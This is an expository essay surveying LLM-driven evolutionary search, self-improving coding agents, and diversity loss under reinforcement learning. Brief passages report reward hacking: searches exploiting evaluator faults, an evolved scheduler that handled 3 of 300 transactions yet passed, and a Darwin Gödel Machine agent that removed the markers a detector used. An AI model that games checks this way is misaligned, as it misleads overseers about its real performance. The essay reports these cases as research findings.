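Several open-source systems imitate AlphaEvolve, which comes from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which people define what counts as a good solution and the system works out how to reach one. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate automatically, and a starting program with markers around the parts that may change. The system then repeats five steps:

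1. It draws a parent program from an archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with a change to the parent's code.
4. The system makes the change and runs the evaluator. Candidates that fail quick early tests never reach the slow ones.
5. It stores promising programs and their scores in the archive.

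AlphaEvolve's archive is based partly on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that keeps the best candidate of each kind. The system uses two models, a fast one that makes many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally makes a better suggestion. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions from small models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better-informed variation probably explains much of this reduction, though AlphaEvolve also gives its models far more context.

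AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method is of the same type, and was the first such improvement in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by using selection to improve a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. The winning program took 15 mutations to produce.

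Another result contradicts Jurvetson's expectation that people won't understand what they evolve. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each job. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the evolved rule gives that machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One where it would take 80 percent of the processing capacity and 20 percent of the memory scores −5.25. The rule avoids filling up one resource while leaving the other idle, and Novikov and colleagues say it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. They preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it. Selection doesn't have to produce inscrutable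 things if the candidates are short programs.

Novikov and colleagues also tested what each part of the system contributed by removing it, using matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time. This version did worse than the full system on both problems, as did a version whose prompts contained no background. Building on earlier results clearly helped, but this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing parent programs by their scores, because the version without evolution lacked both.

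### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others.

They usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. A single call to a language model, which takes a lot of compute, could then start a search through millions of candidates that takes little. This avoids the choice between informed and blind trials in the earlier example of a designer with a limited budget, because the language model's informed step designs the search.

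AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on what people told it. One problem was to find a small Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The goal is to leave out as many of the plane's $q^2$ points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out roughly $q \log q$ points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, it soon found sets that did so. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000.

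The hint only gave the search a more ambitious target, without describing a method, and by Lehman and Stanley's argument that should have helped little. But unlike the simple robots in their maze, a language model has already learned a lot of mathematics, and the target may have led it to use different parts of that knowledge. In the three-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve's solution was a stepping stone for the mathematicians, who simplified it by hand and found a better solution.

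Less informed variation was also sometimes useful. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models produce worse ideas on average but add variety.

"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" suggests that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. It did best when the score improved smoothly. For example, in a problem about how many cylinders can all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the ones that touched. The search also exploited faults in the evaluators, such as checking a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere.

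Setting up a problem took them a few hours at most on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, instead describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right if finding out what an evaluator should have measured takes much longer than writing it. In both, people decided what counted as better.

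### Whether repeated sampling does as well

A language model can also write many programs from the same description without seeing any earlier attempt, and the user then keeps the best one. This is still variation and selection, but there is only one round, so improvements don't accumulate.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared this method with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a second simple method did so on six. The second method showed the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run successfully, regardless of score.

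This second method resembles the minimal requirement in nature that an organism live long enough to reproduce. On the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, it reached 0.0365, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0334 for plain sampling. It seems to have helped there to see earlier programs, but not to choose the highest-scoring ones. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one run of ShinkaEvolve on one problem. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, none of the three came near AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. The simple methods both reached 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

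Reformulating the problem often improved results more than changing the search method. For one inequality, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem gained roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old version. The new formulation came from the researchers rather than from a selection loop.

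Rankings of search methods can also change with the budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system beat two rivals, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems at matched budgets. But when Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary methods across many budgets in *Evolution or Illusion?*, the rankings changed. On one task, the method that ranked last in a single run ranked first when they took the top result of forty runs.

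Researchers usually compare methods by the number of programs the model writes, but an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it is much longer than a bare description of the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. One evolutionary proposal took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. At 27,000 tokens each, 200 proposals use 5.4 million tokens, enough for more than a thousand samples at 5,000 each. Comparing 200 proposals with 200 samples therefore gives sampling less than a fifth of the tokens.

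Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal numbers of tokens, with three evolutionary methods on five tasks:

| Task | Evolution's best score relative to sampling's |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23 to 28 percent better |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 1 percent worse to 5 percent better |
| Packing circles into a square | 1 to 4 percent better |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2 to 4 percent better |
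| Scheduling requests to language models | about equal |

One evolutionary method appeared to be five times as good as sampling at scheduling transactions until its programs were checked. Its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted this. Selection then spread the trick to more programs, and in the worst run the top 69 all used it.

They attribute the pattern to the Heilbronn problem's long path of improvements, which lets editing a good program keep producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt is nearly as good as an edit. Sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of their comparison while evolution had not, so a larger budget could favour evolution more. Most of the results come from one small model. A second model gave the same split on the two mathematical tasks, and results from a third showed that the size of the advantage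 also depends on the model.

Evolution did better in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the task was to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts, while evolution kept improving. Comparing the methods by number of proposals probably favoured evolution again. But if prompting alone had really stopped improving, six times as many attempts might not have helped it much.

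Even where the loop succeeds, a simpler method can sometimes do part of its work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30 percent of the lines these systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, researchers could often match a run's final score by taking one program from the middle of the run and tuning its numerical settings with a standard statistical method. In those cases, selection had produced the program's structure early on, and much of the later search made adjustments that ordinary tuning could have made.

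These results partly support Tyler's argument but also raise a problem for it. A well-informed designer could drop repeated selection on four of the five tasks and lose little. But it took hundreds of runs to discover which four, and the designer in Tyler's argument is supposed to know which method suits the problem.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clearer test of Lehman and Stanley's argument for keeping stepping stones. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

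The system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and surrounding code that provides tools and instructions. Only the code changes, not the model's weights. In every round, the system draws a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits a copy of its code to add it. The copy then takes a programming test, and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

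After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The agents had acquired better editing tools, for example, and a habit of making several attempts and choosing among them. The best one performed about as well as the leading open-source agent that people had designed, though not as well as the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and then removed parts of the method:

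| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always using the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive lowered scores the most, but that comparison is weak because the version without it had to build on its newest agent even when the last change had made that agent worse. Few engineers would do that. The third row is a fairer comparison, because an engineer might well build only on the best version so far. On SWE-bench, giving weaker agents a chance to reproduce added about ten percentage points. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

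Some of the measured gain was probably luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 percent, almost the same as on the 50 exercises used during the search, but the evolved agent's score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 percent. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick agents that got lucky on the test. Gideoni and colleagues found the same effect when programs searched for ways to organise a model's calls on competition mathematics. The winners lost much of their advantage on new problems, where taking a majority vote among several answers did better.

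At least some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were not due to luck, however. When a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaced the one used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. In a side experiment on false claims of tool use, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on.

A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to measure which agents are good ancestors. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by the productivity of a clade, which is an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a poor score can rank highly if its descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the machine's result as 56.7 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, which is not directly comparable with the figures above.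 The measure is informative only after an agent has some descendants, so it helps the search stay with a stepping stone but not recognise a new one.

Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, two of the same researchers, extended this work with other colleagues in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the original system, people had written the procedure that decides what an agent should improve next, and no agent could change it. *Hyperagents* made that procedure part of the code that agents can edit. The new agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at producing agents for a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of that benefit came from the improvement procedure they had developed.

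This is a small instance of what Yudkowsky expected, a system that improves its own search for improvements. It needed the archive as well as self-improvement, since versions that lacked self-improvement or open-ended exploration made little or no progress. In the main experiments, though, people fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

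### Blind changes to a model's weights

Language models made the variation in all these systems well informed. Qiu, Gan and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), and trained language models by changing their weights blindly. An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of a model, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each copy, and gives each copy a score $R_n$. It then moves the original weights $\theta$ towards the noise that did well:

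$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Take the earlier network with a single weight of 3 and a best value of 5, and let the score be $-(\theta-5)^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, two copies with noise of +1 and −1 have weights of 3.1 and 2.9, and score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives 0.80. Dividing by $N\sigma = 0.2$ gives 4, which is the slope of the score at 3, even though the noise was chosen without knowing the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 3.4, the same value gradient descent gave.

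Qiu and colleagues used about thirty copies of the model per step, far fewer than one might expect for a model with billions of weights. They report that their evolution strategy outperformed standard reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, gave more consistent results between runs and was less prone to exploiting the reward. Reinforcement learning has to determine which parts of a long answer contributed to the reward, whereas an evolution strategy needs only an overall score for each copy.

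However, gradient descent had already trained these models on huge amounts of text, so blind variation was refining models that directed search had built. The method also discards every copy, even the best, after adding its contribution to the average, which leaves one lineage and no store of alternatives.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind used a population of agents that did not compete to reproduce. They were looking for a better learning rule, the procedure by which an agent changes after each experience. They represented the rule as a neural network, let many agents learn by it in many environments, and used gradients to adjust it so that the agents would earn more reward. On a standard set of Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed rules designed by people, and it also performed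 well on tasks that were not used in the search. Natural selection gave animals their ways of learning, and here a directed search produced the same kind of thing. The agents supplied the varied experience that the designers needed.

Blind variation may have a more lasting use when the task keeps changing. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, proves that random changes to a fully trained model can't be expected to help in a fixed environment, but that a group of deliberately altered models can do better than any single one when the environment shifts unpredictably. Suppose the best value of a setting is now 0 and will soon jump to +1 or −1, with equal probability. If error is the square of the distance from the best value, a model at 0 will have an error of 1 after the jump. Of two altered models at +1 and −1, one will have an error of 0 and the other 4. Their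 average error, 2, is worse, but a system that quickly switches to relying on the more accurate model will soon make almost no error.

In Kruijssen's simulations, the altered group contained the best model after about 80 percent of changes. The simulations used simple artificial problems, and the system still needs some results after a change to learn which model to trust. A designer could use the same results to retrain a single model, so the advantage depends on whether choosing among existing models is faster than retraining. Where it is, designers can deliberately keep variants that look useless today in case a later change makes them useful.

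### How much of AI research has an automatic score

Nearly all of these searches relied on a score that a program could calculate, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. The systems changed programs, prompts, weights and even their own methods of improvement, but selection remained a tool under its users' control because people chose what the scores measured. False successes occurred where people had chosen badly. Selection was valuable where improvements build on one another, but added little where a good model could simply try again. None of the experiments tested selection without a goal.

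Much of AI research has no such score, because someone has to decide which question is worth asking or whether a surprising result is real. Even so, AI systems do a growing share of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work. The figure includes work that Claude leads by any method, so it does not separate work that involves a selection loop from work in which a model reasons its way to a design.

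## Whether trained AI systems lose the variety that a search needs

A model that leads research chooses which ideas to test as well as how to test them. If it keeps proposing the same few ideas, testing them more carefully won't uncover any others. People who doubt that design can replace selection sometimes argue that natural selection produces variety, while training a system for a goal reduces it.

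The claim about natural selection is wrong as it stands, because selection by itself removes variety. In the earlier model where type A leaves twice as many offspring as type B, A's share rises from 10 to 99 percent in ten generations. As Kruijssen notes, selection alone makes a living population more uniform, and mutation and recombination restore the variety.

### Where nature's variety comes from

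Isolation adds to the variety from mutation and recombination by keeping populations different. Animals on two islands undergo different mutations and face different conditions, and a type that takes over one island cannot replace the animals on the other.

Variety also lasts when types leave more offspring while they are rare. Suppose birds learn to hunt whichever colour of moth is most common. Type A leaves $1.5 - p$ offspring on average and type B leaves $0.5 + p$, where $p$ is A's share of the population, so each type leaves more offspring than the other only while it is the rarer one. The earlier formula then takes A from 10 percent to 21, 32, 41 and 45 percent in four generations, and its share eventually settles at 50 percent. Selection preserves both types here only because each one's success falls as it spreads.

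A fair comparison therefore sets training against the combination of selection and these other processes. Designers can copy these processes, since novelty search rewards rarity and MAP-Elites gives each kind of candidate its own niche. Developers don't usually use either method when they train a language model for a goal. If the model loses variety, the cause may be the absence of such methods rather than the goal itself.

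### How similar language models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

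When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline overstates repetition, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent in one of Jiang and colleagues'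 tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

Newer models still have the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics, and each model's answers on a topic had an average similarity of about 0.8. For time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows whether they would make it less often than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online for comparison but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

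Similar answers also don't prove that training for a goal made them similar, since the models may have learned the favourite answer from human text. Random choices are better evidence, because the right mixture of answers is known. *Sample What You Say* (2026) recounts a finding by Jang and colleagues that models tuned to follow instructions tend to give one answer repeatedly when asked to choose at random. The tendency grows with each stage of training after the initial training on text. Yet the same models can correctly describe the mixture they are supposed to produce, so training seems to have narrowed their behaviour more than their knowledge. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one corrective prompt tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs.

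### One attempt or a hundred

A narrower range of answers would be harmless if the model kept the good ones. Researchers can test whether it does on problems with checkable answers. Developers also use such problems to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

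Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the earlier formula gives a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 60 percent of the time and the other three never:

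| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt. With 24 or more attempts, the base model does better because it still has some chance of solving every problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's work on 25 problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Making the trained model's output more random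 helped it a little but did not close the gap.

Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, so the base model's advantage is useful only where something can check the answers. AlphaEvolve can use a rare success because it runs every program through an evaluator, but a person who asks for medical advice a hundred times and gets one good answer can't tell which one it is.

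### Where the missing solutions go

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses a number puzzle because a program can list every solution. For example, a player making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can write $4 \times 9 - 5 - 7$ or $7 \times (9-5) - 4$. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the share of first attempts that succeeded rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent. Over the same period, the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7 to 11.1 percent.

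However, the untrained model had found only 9.7 percent, because it rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it.

The trained model could still produce some of the lost solutions when their openings were written for it. Zhou and Li gave the model openings to puzzle solutions that it had almost stopped using, such as "4 ×". It then completed a valid solution of that kind 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when it had to choose the opening itself.

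The reward is part of the reason. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness does not depend on how a model divides its attempts among correct solutions. A model that always gives one correct solution gets the same reward as a model that alternates between two. But a correct solution that the model happens to produce more often is also reinforced more often, so it becomes even more common. Similarly, in a small population, one of two equally fit types eventually takes over by chance.

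Developers can recover some lost variety from stored older versions of a model. When Zhou and Li mixed some of the weights from step 50 into the later model, it found 37 percent more of the valid solutions with no loss of accuracy on the first attempt. In nature, a variant that dies out everywhere can return only if mutation produces it again.

### Whether reinforcement learning can add anything new

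Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Work from 2026 is divided on this.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the totals hide real gains. They found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Over the whole run, though, the model lost more solvable problems than it gained.

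They blame the narrowing on too much practice on problems the model can already solve. If its chance on a problem is one in eight, the probability of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion, so further practice cannot noticeably improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on fewer solutions. On two sets of difficult problems, three-quarters of the training schedule raised average first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Developers could therefore have avoided much of the narrowing by stopping early, with almost no loss in first-attempt accuracy.

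Chen and colleagues also tried concentrating the training on problems that the model had hardly solved or not solved at all. The table compares this with a standard method on a general mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, and a harder competition, AIME 2025:

| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
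| Standard | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Concentrated on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method scored a point or two lower on the first attempt but recovered the range that standard training had lost. On AIME it surpassed the base model, although ten percentage points there is only three problems out of thirty. The results come from one set of training problems and from models of about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

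Stronger evidence that training can produce new strategies comes from an artificial language in which researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space it had, and rewarded it only for the final answer. Before this second stage of training, the network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine rules. For example, it might replace "bae" with "a" in one step, which the rules allow but its first training had never shown.

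A second version of the network, which learned by imitating its own successful attempts, did worse than the one trained by reinforcement learning, and its progress soon levelled off. A successful attempt can contain a harmless false step, which imitation copies along with the rest. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that appeared more often in those than in successful ones. Yudkowsky's complaint that evolution tests whole organisms applies to the imitating network, which kept or discarded each attempt as a whole. Both versions tried plenty of shortcuts, but reinforcement learning was better at separating valid shortcuts from invalid ones.

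Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when an existing language model had to simplify logic circuits. *PRISM* (2026) also reports that an 8-billion-weight model began solving programming problems on which its success rate had been zero.

Other results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, could solve all 29 school mathematics problems that reinforcement learning seemed to have taught it to solve. Much longer training of a model that had apparently stopped improving did raise its accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the researchers consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19. The researchers cancelled a longer training run as a result,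 but they had not tried the methods for which others claim larger gains from long training. *BroRL* (2025) attributes some plateaus in long training to too few attempts at each problem, and reports that a stalled model improved again when it made more.

None of these experiments can prove that an ability was absent beforehand. By the rule for testing unreadable systems, 1,024 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 0.3 percent. The difference between absent and very rare matters less to someone running a search, because a solution that appears once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a thousand. Training that makes such a solution common therefore extends the search in practice, even if the system could already produce it before the training.

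### Asking for variety and rewarding it

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes training that combines a score for an answer's quality with a score for how much its meaning differs from that of the model's other answers. On competition mathematics, models trained this way did better than models trained for quality alone, both on the first attempt and over many attempts. On creative writing and general instructions, their answers were better and more novel. If these results hold up, increasing variety need not reduce quality, because a model that tries more things during training has more good ones to learn from.

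Rewarding randomness is less effective. In *POPE* (2026), researchers gave a model extra reward for choosing each next word less predictably while it trained on hard problems. It solved about as few as it did under ordinary training, and its choices became so random that it never recovered. Novelty search had a similar problem in the open maze.

Prompting takes far less compute than retraining. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. A model that would tell the same joke in five separate conversations has to come up with four others when it writes a list of five.

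Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for every answer the model could give, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, a small Llama model covered 93.8 percent of the correct ones when asked for probabilities and 92.4 percent when not. GPT-4o covered 87.2 percent with probabilities and 92.8 percent without.

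Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. This more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Among answers the researchers' labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and nobody checked the quality of the new metaphors.

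A designer who wants useful variety has to ask for different ideas, because different wording alone gives a search little to work with. Results from Zhou and Li's puzzle suggest that the opening decision matters most, but asking the model to use a different method did not bring back the missing solutions. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes one approach that tries to vary that decision by having the model draw a plan with extra randomness and then carry it out with the usual amount. Where a program can check answers, researchers can test such methods by counting distinct correct solutions, but they have no comparable test for a stepping stone whose value will appear only later.

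### Whether rival laboratories are separate lineages

If one model is narrow, a search could use several from different companies. This helps more if the models fail on different projects. Suppose ten models each have a 20 percent chance of proposing the idea that a project needs. If their chances are independent, at least one will propose it 89 percent of the time. If the models are effectively copies, the figure is 20 percent. If they act as copies in half of all projects and independently in the rest, it is 55 percent.

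Existing models are somewhere between identical and completely different. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be one if every model wrote in a completely distinctive way, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The average similarity between models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is roughly the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas about the same topic. These measurements can't show how often the models would miss the same discovery.

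AI laboratories train on much of the same public text and copy one another's methods, so they lack the isolation that keeps island populations distinct. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and text written by other models may explain the resemblance between models, but they can't confirm this because companies keep their training details secret.

Training a model on a rival's output can even widen the range of problems it solves. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. Migration between islands similarly brings new variants to each population while making the populations more alike. If every laboratory learned from the same few models, each laboratory's models could gain range while the industry as a whole became less varied.

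A company could also keep its own models different on purpose, as Kruijssen did in simulations. In those simulations, deliberate mutation helped most when the models drifted at about the same rate as their environment. A developer rarely knows that rate in advance, so Kruijssen outlines a controller that would adjust the amount of mutation as conditions change.

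## Whether a designed search can keep producing new things

Keeping many variants doesn't guarantee that they will produce anything new. A company could maintain ten different models and get the same ten kinds of idea from them forever. Natural selection has produced new forms of life for billions of years, whereas artificial searches usually have a burst of novelty and then produce little that is new. Zare treats this contrast as one of the main unsolved problems in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. To explain it, researchers first need a way to tell when a search has stopped producing new things.

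### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of items, such as aircraft designs. After seeing the first $t$ items, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

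- *Novelty*: after any later item, a less predictable one eventually comes. For every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is some $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- *Learnability*: seeing more of the series makes each later item easier to predict. Whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

With invented numbers, an open-ended series might look like this:

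| Items seen so far | Error on item 10 | Error on item 20 | Error on item 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Errors rise along each row and fall down each column. A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because once an observer learns that the static is random, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. An engineering student could learn the principles behind a series of aircraft designs, but a mouse never could.

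The definition sets no minimum for how much less predictable the items must become. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy the novelty condition without reaching 1. Because nobody can observe a system forever, Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

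In the 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed a test that uses counts instead of predictions to judge whether an evolving system keeps producing new things. Each component of the system, such as a gene or a species, gets a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. Researchers compare the counts with those from a copy of the system in which survival is random, to discount persistence due to luck. The system passes if it keeps producing components that persist longer than luck would explain. But researchers can't tell from the counts whether a successful new component differs in any interesting way from the old ones.

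*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes three kinds of novelty distinguished by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation fits an existing model of the system, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the concepts used to build models. They call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations.

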